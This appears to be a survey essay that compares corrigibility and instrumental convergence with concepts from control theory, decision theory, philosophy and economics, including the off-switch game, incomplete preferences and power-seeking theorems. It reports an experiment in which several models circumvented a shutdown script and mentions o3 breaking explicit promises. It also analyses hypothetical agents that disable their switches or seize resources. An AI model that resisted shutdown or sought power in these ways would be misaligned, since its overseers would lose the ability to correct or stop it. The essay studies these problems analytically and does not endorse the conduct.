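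A cart on a frictionless track has two state variables, position and velocity. At each step, its position increases by its velocity and its velocity increases by the push u. B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so the cart is controllable. To move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10, we push it by 10 and then by −10.

Suppose the cart carries a program that can disconnect the motor that pushes it. Let s be 1 if the motor is connected and 0 if it isn't, so that each step adds s × u to the velocity. The cart is as controllable as before if the program leaves the motor connected, but no sequence of inputs has any effect if the program disconnects it. Which of these the program does depends on its goals, which the matrices don't describe.

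The cart without the program has no preference about its inputs. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) draws the same distinction between two AI systems. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. An imagined agent called Robot knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down also depends on its own goals, and staying on helps with almost any goal.

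An agent can therefore be controllable without being corrigible, and vice versa. An agent that always tries to keep people from its power cable, but never succeeds, is controllable but not corrigible. If a cooperative agent's radio breaks, nobody can control it, but it is still corrigible.

*Supervisory control* has two meanings. In one, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when necessary, as a pilot does with an autopilot. The other comes from a theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. A supervisor observes events, such as a machine starting or breaking down, and can disable some kinds of event but not others. It can keep the system within a specification only if none of the events it can't disable would violate that specification. An engineer could include "the robot disables its switch" among the events. If the supervisor can't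 prevent that event, the theory doesn't guarantee that the switch will keep working. A corrigible robot could disable its switch but doesn't, and the theory can't represent this because it treats any possible event as one that may happen.

A *manual override* lets a person take over from an automatic system. The shutdown button is an override, whereas corrigibility concerns how the agent behaves toward the button.

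*Fail-safe design* ensures that a failure leaves a system in a safe state. Many trains need air pressure to hold their brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. This protects passengers if a hose bursts, but not if an agent controlling the train maintains the hoses so that it can keep moving. Fail-safe design does help with the question of what shutting down should involve, which Soares and colleagues leave open. If an agent is putting up a building when someone presses the shutdown button, stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building could keep part of the agent running for days.

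Current AI systems are no longer quite like MuZero. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models received a message warning that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

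Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining how to comply. The original request may have been unclear, and Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown. But the models acted on their own shutdown mechanism, and a description of the mechanism alone would not predict that. Because fixed tests like this one can leak into training data, *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks.

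### Perrier's proposal

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. In Perrier's view, much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare, and researchers have no common scheme for describing which part of an AI system a method acts on. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and behavior to effects on society.

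A toy example links two of the layers. Let w be a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, and let u be the change that the training algorithm makes:

> next w = w − u + noise

A measure of the model's behavior, such as toxicity, is a linear combination of the model's weights, w, plus noise. With quadratic costs, control theory has a standard method for estimating the weights from the behavior and choosing the best changes to them.

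Without the noise, this system is controllable in a single step, because the developers can reach any weights by setting u to the difference between the old weights and the new ones. Real developers can also overwrite a model's weights, but the model might still try to stop them, so even perfect control over training doesn't imply corrigibility.

Perrier never translates corrigibility, mentioning it only once, in a list of alignment research. Controllability also appears once, without a definition. The closest concept in the paper is a *differential game*, in which a controller chooses inputs to lower a cost while an adversary chooses disturbances to raise it. Engineers could use such a game to plan for a system that resists them, which would help people keep control of the system without making it corrigible.

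Perrier answers the objection that large models are too complex for this kind of mathematics. Control theory has methods for uncertain systems, and even approximate models can give useful safety bounds. This is a reasonable defense of the wider proposal, but the difficulty with corrigibility doesn't come from complexity. The cart with the program is about as simple as a system can be, and its matrices still leave out the program's goals.

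### Learning despite interruptions

*Safe interruptibility* is closer to corrigibility because it concerns an agent that learns from being stopped. Suppose people often halt a delivery robot on a busy street. The robot gets less reward there, so it may learn to avoid busy streets or to keep people away from its off switch.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modeled the off switch as an interruption that forces an agent to change its policy, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains. Some learning algorithms are *off-policy*, which means they can learn the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Orseau and Armstrong showed that such algorithms learn the same policy with interruptions as without them, if there are limits on how often the interruptions occur.

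Safe interruptibility is narrower than corrigibility. It keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns about its task, but it doesn't require the agent to be honest or to build interruptible successors. If the best policy for the task includes disabling the switch used to interrupt the agent, the agent could still learn that policy.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason an agent might have to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

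Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and the person knows which. The robot's choices are then worth:

> act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
> switch off: 0
> defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action only if it is harmful. Without the person, the robot could do no better than 0, so the person's judgment is worth 6. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*, and had already proved that free information never makes the best decision worse on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to that theorem.

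The result depends on the robot being unsure. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and it has no reason to wait. It also depends on the person's judgment. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

> 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This is positive as long as the person is wrong less than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). The threshold is lower for a more confident robot.

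| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

Past the limit in the first row, the robot switches itself off. In the other rows, it goes ahead without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find the same tradeoff between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a fallible person again leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

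Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want isn't much use. They also have to consider what each side can observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing, when each may lack information the other has. Measures that seem likely to help, such as giving the person more information, can make the robot avoid shutdown more often.

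The substitution test separates deference in this game from corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets its programmers switch it off even when it is confident that they are wrong. In this game, a robot that is 99% sure of its action and expects the person to err 5% of the time won't let the person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They think, for example, that a self-driving car with a toddler alone on board shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

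Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about utility as a general solution. They imagine an agent that should maximize people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain about what produces it. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether to maximize satisfaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another gap. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

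### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's approach doesn't rely on the agent wanting what people want. Thornley's version of the *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley notes that this is narrower than corrigibility, which also includes demands about repairs, modification and new agents.

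Thornley proves three theorems that apply not only to expected-utility maximizers but also to other agents. The first is that an agent that meets six fairly mild conditions will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed.

The second explains why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short run, which ends with an early shutdown, or a long run, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose also that its preferences are *complete*, so that for any two options it either prefers one or values them equally. It can then value each short run equally with at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

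According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about later results, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

One way out is to give up completeness. Someone might be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and still be unable to after the law firm offers another $1,000. Decision theorists call this a *preferential gap*. It differs from valuing the two careers equally, because then the extra money would make the person choose law. A fact-finding agent could prefer more facts to fewer when comparing short runs with each other or long runs with each other, but have a preferential gap between any short run and any long one. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

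Thornley described this as work in progress in 2024. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in a simple grid game, where they collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose among the possible game lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that an agent that picks a game's length at random gets fewer coins than an ordinary agent. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game allows two. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets two coins, while the random agent gets 1.5 on average. If the long game allows 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5, and the gap can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues' main measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible one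 for the length it chose. Thorstad says they are aware of this limitation.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need such preferences. A dog may want to eat something foul and still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Such an agent would violate one of the first theorem's conditions, which requires it not to care whether it has tampered with the button if the results are the same.

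Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. He and Thorstad therefore disagree largely about what training can instill. Thorstad expects a reasonably well-trained agent to respect people enough to heed an urgent warning, while Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if the agent lacks that respect.

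Despite these differences, the two approaches are compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the *assistance game*, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The assistance game is a more general version of the off-switch game.

### Putting obedience first

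Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to the five requirements and proves that one kind of agent meets them. It has five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

- waiting for a person's approval
- keeping the off switch as it is
- telling the truth
- avoiding irreversible effects
- doing the task

The agent still maximizes a single total, but the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. In the off-switch example, suppose waiting scores 100 points, and acting without approval or switching itself off scores −100. The task is worth between −20 and 10, so it can't outweigh a difference of 200. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that the action is good and the person with the switch is a toddler.

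Nayebi proves that neither this kind of obedience nor doing good guarantees the other. The proof that people benefit on average also assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutting down, a condition the toddler wouldn't meet.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act many times and build other agents, provided that the new agents inherit the same scores. If an agent learns the scores with small errors, the probability that it will break the rules still has an upper limit.

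The match with corrigibility is still incomplete. The second score penalizes any change in the probability that the switch works, so an agent would lose as many points for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. The five requirements don't cover repairs, but Soares and colleagues' broader definition of corrigibility does.

Soares and colleagues also warned against adding penalties for bad behavior to a utility function. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In Nayebi's proof, the difficulty remains in the scores, since the guarantee is only as good as the measures of truthfulness and harm behind them. Nayebi reports that the available measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens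 (pieces of text) but will need better data for agents that work for hours.

No method can check every possible agent for corrigibility. For any computer program, we can build an agent that waits for the program to finish and then disables its own off switch. A method that could always tell whether an agent would ever misbehave could therefore also tell whether any program would ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. However, Nayebi shows that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps.

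*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from the agent's goal instead of a fixed list of scores, and presents a way to convert any goal into a corrigible version. The converted goal meets four of the five requirements. Meeting the other one, which concerns new agents, requires an extension.

### Incorrigible beliefs

Philosophers used the word *incorrigible* long before alignment researchers did. In epistemology, the study of knowledge, an incorrigible belief is one that its holder can't be mistaken about. The usual example is the belief that one is in pain. If someone writes that an AI system's belief that it should keep running is incorrigible, an epistemologist would take this to mean that the system must be right. An alignment researcher would take it to mean that nobody can talk the system out of the belief, which is worrying mainly because the system could be wrong.

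### Verdicts

Neither control theory nor decision theory had a term for corrigibility. The closest matches are recent attempts to formalize all or part of it, most of which appeared after the term was coined. Decision theory supplied much of the mathematics for these attempts, including the value of information and incomplete preferences.

| Proposed counterpart | What it leaves out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
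| controllability | whether the system will leave its inputs alone | no equivalent; it describes what inputs can do |
| supervisory control | why a system might not resist its supervisor | no equivalent; it describes an arrangement for oversight |
| manual override | the agent's behavior toward the override | no equivalent; it names the button |
| fail-safe design | systems that work to avoid the safe state | partial equivalent, overlapping; useful for defining a safe shutdown |
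| safe interruptibility | honesty, successors and plans to disable the switch | partial equivalent, narrower |
| deference in the off-switch game | obedience when the agent is confident that the person is wrong | partial equivalent, overlapping |
| Thornley's shutdown problem | repairs, modification and successors | partial equivalent, narrower |
| Nayebi's five scores | repairs to a broken switch | partial equivalent, the closest of these |
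| incorrigible belief, in epistemology | – | false friend |

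## Instrumental convergence in philosophy and economics

Instrumental convergence makes corrigibility hard to achieve, because avoiding shutdown and keeping its current goals help an agent achieve almost any goal. Older fields had no word for corrigibility, but they have several for means that serve many ends, so instrumental convergence seems the easiest of the five coined terms to translate.

### Three claims in one thesis

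Omohundro took much of the argument from economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) starts from the expected utility theorem of microeconomics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have circular preferences like these. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI system to look for such flaws in itself and remove them until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. It would then protect itself and its utility function. It would also acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it wouldn't particularly care whom it hurt. Omohundro warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would break into other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

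In Bostrom's more careful version of the thesis, some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also gave exceptions. A sea squirt larva, for example, needs its brain to find a rock, but digests part of that brain once it has attached itself permanently. But a system that only has to make 32 paperclips might use any amount of resources to check its count, if using them had no downside for it. Bostrom concluded that a system built to calculate pi would turn on people as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

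Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such statements run together:

- *Usefulness*: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophe*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

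Money illustrates the differences between these claims. It is useful to nearly everyone and most people try to earn some, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues from an agent's incentives to gain power to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and that argument requires the catastrophe claim.

### Usefulness and primary goods

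John Rawls made a version of the usefulness claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined *primary goods* as things a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He asked readers to imagine people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own aims in life. These people can still choose, because they know that more primary goods will probably help them. Someone predicting the behavior of an AI system with unknown goals reasons in much the same way.

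"Primary goods" is narrower than what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Rawls's primary goods are things a society can distribute among its citizens. They include the social bases of self-respect, which are no use to a chess robot, and exclude computing power. Rawls also used a broader phrase, "all-purpose means", which can replace "convergent instrumental value" in the claim about usefulness without changing whether the claim is true. For example, if energy is useful for almost any goal, it is an all-purpose means.

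Pairing instrumental convergence with Rawls's primary goods also raises old objections. In 1973 Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods serve individualists better than people with other ways of life. In the same year Kenneth Arrow pointed out that comparing people's total primary goods requires first deciding how much each good is worth relative to the others. Rawls later redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, so the definition no longer depended on what every rational person would want. Both objections apply to the claim that "power" is useful for almost any goal, and Arrow's reappeared in mathematical form in 2025.

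### Having something and pursuing it

Philosophers call the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends *instrumental rationality*. An instrumentally rational agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it, because whether pursuing something is rational also depends on the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow explains that a billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become a billionaire because that would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, it would be irrational for an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

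Gallow argues that we can't answer this by saying everything would have little cost for a superintelligent system, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. That answer would assume something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown.

The word "rational" also needs careful translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone has reason to do from what it would be coherent for them to do. On some theories, someone with a mad end has no reason to take the means to it, although doing so would be coherent. Only coherence matters for predicting an AI system's behavior, because a paperclip maximizer will make paperclips whether or not there is anything good about them.

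### Two doors

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the pursuit claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example shows the main idea. Three outcomes lie behind door A and one behind door B. An agent goes through one door, can't come back, and takes the best outcome there. We don't know what the agent values, so we treat the value it places on each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind door A with probability 3/4.

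Turner and colleagues use a weaker assumption. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the three outcomes behind door A and the one behind door B. The 10 is behind door A in 18 of them and behind door B in six, so most assignments favor A. More generally, if the futures open to an agent on one side include a relabeled copy of those on the other, and the two sides don't overlap, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the larger side as favor the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, like the outcome behind door B, so most rearrangements favor avoiding it.

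They define an agent's *power* in a state s as the average value it could attain from there:

> power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could get from s onward under R, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts a long sum of rewards into an average reward per step.

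If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with only one place to go has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose where to stay has a power of 2/3 with two places and 3/4 with three. So the agent has a power of 1/2 behind door B and 3/4 behind door A.

Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing becomes visible as soon as door A has a price. In the table, the four values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent subtracts the price from the value of whatever it finds behind A.

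| Price of opening door A | Power behind door A | Chance that the agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 27% |

Door A would give the agent the same power in every row, but at the highest price the agent usually goes through door B.

This definition also risks circularity, because it makes power useful almost automatically. Turner conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that an early result connecting power with convergence was "a bit tautological". Gallow makes a similar complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Cost-free power is worth having, but so are cost-free birthday candles, so the definition gives no reason to predict that robots will seek power.

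### Flexibility, option value and the turnpike

Economists had a formula like Turner's four decades earlier. In 1979 David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, like a diner who picks a restaurant in the morning. Suppose the diner never prefers a shorter menu to a longer one that includes it, and also meets a technical condition on how menus combine. Kreps proved that the diner then acts as if maximizing

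> value of a menu = sum, over possible future tastes, of the value of the best item for that taste

Kreps called this a *preference for flexibility*. Both formulas take the best available result for each possible set of tastes, then add or average these results. They differ in whose uncertainty they describe. Kreps's diner doesn't know whether fish or steak will appeal that evening, so he has a reason to want both on the menu. Turner's agent knows its own reward function, and only the people trying to predict it are uncertain. If the agent knows that the best outcome is behind door B, it gains nothing from having three options behind door A. "Preference for flexibility" therefore can't replace "power-seeking tendency", even though the mathematics is nearly the same.

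*Option value*, in the sense that environmental economists developed in the 1970s, differs in the same way. Suppose a town can build a dam worth 12 in a valley that would be worth either 20 or nothing as a park, with equal probability. The town will find out which next year. Building now is worth 12, and keeping the park whatever happens is worth 10 on average. Waiting a year is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16, if the delay costs nothing, so the option to decide later adds 4. It adds nothing if the town already knows what the park is worth. An AI system has this reason to keep its options open when it is uncertain about the world or its own future tasks, but our uncertainty does not give it that reason.

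Turner and colleagues mention a third relative in economics, *turnpike theory*, which fits the pursuit claim better in this respect. Suppose several planners want to finish with different mixes of factories, farms and machines. If their plans are long enough and production meets certain conditions, they should all spend most of the time near the same path of fast growth and turn toward their own targets only near the end. Drivers bound for different towns use the same highway for a similar reason. The planners converge even though each knows its own goal. The theory is narrower than the pursuit claim because it covers only capital accumulation in a model economy. It also requires a long plan, which the milk-fetching system doesn't have.

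### Empowerment

In machine learning, *empowerment* is a measure of how much an agent can do. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that an agent can send, through its actions, to its own later sensor readings. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can bring about and tell apart. An agent has about 1.6 bits of empowerment behind door A and none behind door B, so empowerment ranks the doors in the same order as Turner's measure.

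The two measures can disagree because empowerment counts the states an agent can reach, while Turner's measure also reflects how much the agent would gain by reaching them. Turner and colleagues describe two rooms with two states each. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately. An agent that starts in a state where it can stay has 1 bit of empowerment in both rooms, because it can be in either state at any later step. But when γ is close to 1, its power is about 0.67 in the right-hand room and 0.58 in the left-hand one, since in the left-hand room it may be unable to stay where the reward is highest.

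Programmers sometimes give an agent empowerment as its goal, but the pursuit claim is about agents with other goals. Empowerment has been more useful for thinking about how an agent affects people's power. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which an agent that minimized a person's empowerment acted as an opponent, and agents that maximized it were helpful. They add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power for itself will take it from others.

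### Random desires

Philosophers have tested the instrumental convergence thesis with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With four acts, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing any given one.

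Gallow found three biases in Sia's choices. Sia tends to favor acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result might be wonderful or terrible for Sia, while an act with many possible results averages good ones with bad ones, so the uncertain act is less often the best choice and also less often the worst. In one example with three acts, their probabilities of being the best choice are 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia also tends to preserve its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to favor acts that allow more choices later.

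None of these is a bias toward survival, intelligence or resources as such. Sia might leave more to chance by improving its own mind, since it can't know what it would choose afterward. Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. A system that loves calculating pi might not want to stop calculating to conquer the world. Formal models often exclude this possibility by assuming that two different acts can lead to the same outcome.

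Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias toward preserving desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This fits a common view in philosophy, on which someone who intends an end but not the means can become coherent either by intending the means or by giving up the end. The argument seems less persuasive when the agent looks ahead. A chess program deciding today whether to let someone rewrite it tomorrow still has the goal of winning at chess, and being rewritten would make winning less likely.

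*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, and finds some truth in the thesis. Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. The agent's power at any point is the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) it can still bring about. Tarsney compares the power of different positions in four ways and asks how likely an agent with random goals is to choose the more powerful one.

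| What the more powerful position offers | An agent with random goals chooses it |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | more often than not |
| more than the other in every direction | almost always |
| a copy of every lottery the other offers, with outcomes swapped, and more | at least half the time |
| a swapped copy, and more in every direction | more often than not |

Survival fits the top row if a surviving agent can always do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. Money comes close to fitting the second row, to the extent that it helps with any goal. These agents value greater power, so they may also accept a small risk to get it. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet the conditions in the top two rows, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

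Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values one at 1 and the rest at 0.

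| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best one. Which position offers more power depends on which kind of agent is more common. Arrow raised the same problem with primary goods, and in this setting Tarsney could turn it into a theorem.

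### From power to catastrophe

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that power-seeking agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad accepts their theorems but disputes this conjecture. An agent with more power in Turner and colleagues' sense is better able to achieve its goals, which might be to drink green tea or save the whales.

Thorstad also uses the counting argument's own reasoning to undermine it, by adding a third door that leads to "Dreamland", where an agent can move among many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the other doors lead to four outcomes in total, the reasoning about doors A and B gives a 99.6% chance that the best state lies in Dreamland. If that is right, we could make most AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value the Dreamland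 states about equally, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

Even a correct count may be weak evidence about a particular agent. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street, and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same proportion that favored door A. But a decent person didn't have a 75% chance of turning out a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

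How much comfort this offers depends on how well training works. Thorstad points out that language models understand morality fairly well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Such answers are weak evidence about conduct, since a model can know what people want and act otherwise, as o3 did when it broke explicit promises in Højmark and colleagues' tests. Thorstad's claim that no known case of a misgeneralized goal comes close to the catastrophe claim is better supported.

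Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds that Bostrom's argument also lacks an account it needs of what it is to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts that philosophers have proposed, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis.

Tarsney identifies the circumstances in which the thesis would be most worrying. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximizer can do better, whatever its goals. Two agents that disagree about which smaller kinds of power are worth having would both want it. A system with a good chance of near-absolute power would therefore be inclined to seek it, unless doing so required too great a sacrifice or it already expected to do very well without that power. In a world of many strong rivals, the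 thesis predicts much less.

One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking. Each then has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fight over power only when they want different things and won't give way.

Thomas Hobbes described such a fight in *Leviathan* in 1651. He attributed to all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", and explained that people can't be sure of keeping what they have without getting more. This is the closest older precedent for the catastrophe claim, since Hobbes derives conflict from ordinary goals without assuming that anyone is greedy. But Hobbes's people fear one another because they are roughly equal, and any of them can kill any other. Bostrom's superintelligence might have no equals, so fear of rivals can't explain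 why it would go to extremes. It would need some other reason, such as a goal that more resources would always help it achieve or a wish to be safe from people.

### Verdicts

Philosophers' own vocabulary did expose a gap between the two things "instrumental convergence" names, a fact about means and a prediction about agents. Bostrom moves from the first to the second with the word "implying" in his definition. He had listed some of the drawbacks that can stop an agent from pursuing useful means, but Gallow and Thorstad treated the step as a separate claim that needs its own argument. Comparison with Kreps exposes another gap, since our uncertainty about an agent's goals gives the agent no reason to want flexibility. No single older term can replace "instrumental convergence", because its three claims have different translations.

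| Claim | Older term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| usefulness | all-purpose means | exact equivalent |
| usefulness | primary goods | partial equivalent, narrower; limited to what a society can distribute |
| pursuit | instrumental rationality | partial equivalent, broader; it covers means to any goal, including unusual ones |
| pursuit | preference for flexibility, option value | partial equivalents, overlapping; the agent itself must be uncertain |
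| pursuit | turnpike theory | partial equivalent, narrower; limited to long plans for building up capital |
| pursuit, with "power" as the means | empowerment | partial equivalent, overlapping; it ignores what the reachable states are worth |
| catastrophe | Hobbes's desire for power | partial equivalent, overlapping; it depends on rivals of similar strength |

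## Whether crosswalks have reduced duplicated work

Comparing instrumental convergence with older ideas exposed gaps in the argument for it, so a pairing can teach people something. It doesn't follow that pairings have saved anyone from repeating old work. That depends on what researchers did after a translation appeared, and several kinds of event would count as evidence:

- Someone drops or redirects a project because a translation revealed earlier work.
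- Someone imports a method from another field by way of a translation.
- Papers in one field cite the other more often after a crosswalk appears.

The most direct evidence that a crosswalk reduced duplicated work would be a project dropped because of it, but dropped projects are hard to find because they don't produce papers. Imported methods do appear in papers, though the researchers might have found them anyway. Citations are easy to count, but researchers can cite work they haven't used, and citations between two fields may rise for other reasons.

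### How separate the fields are

The large quantitative studies examine how separate fields are rather than whether they duplicate work, and they cover a different pair of fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics studies harms such as biased decisions and unaccountable use of data, while AI safety concentrates on dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 using a list of 114 safety keywords, a list of 102 ethics keywords and a language model as a second filter. They labeled a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one list and "mixed" if it matched both, then labeled authors according to their papers.

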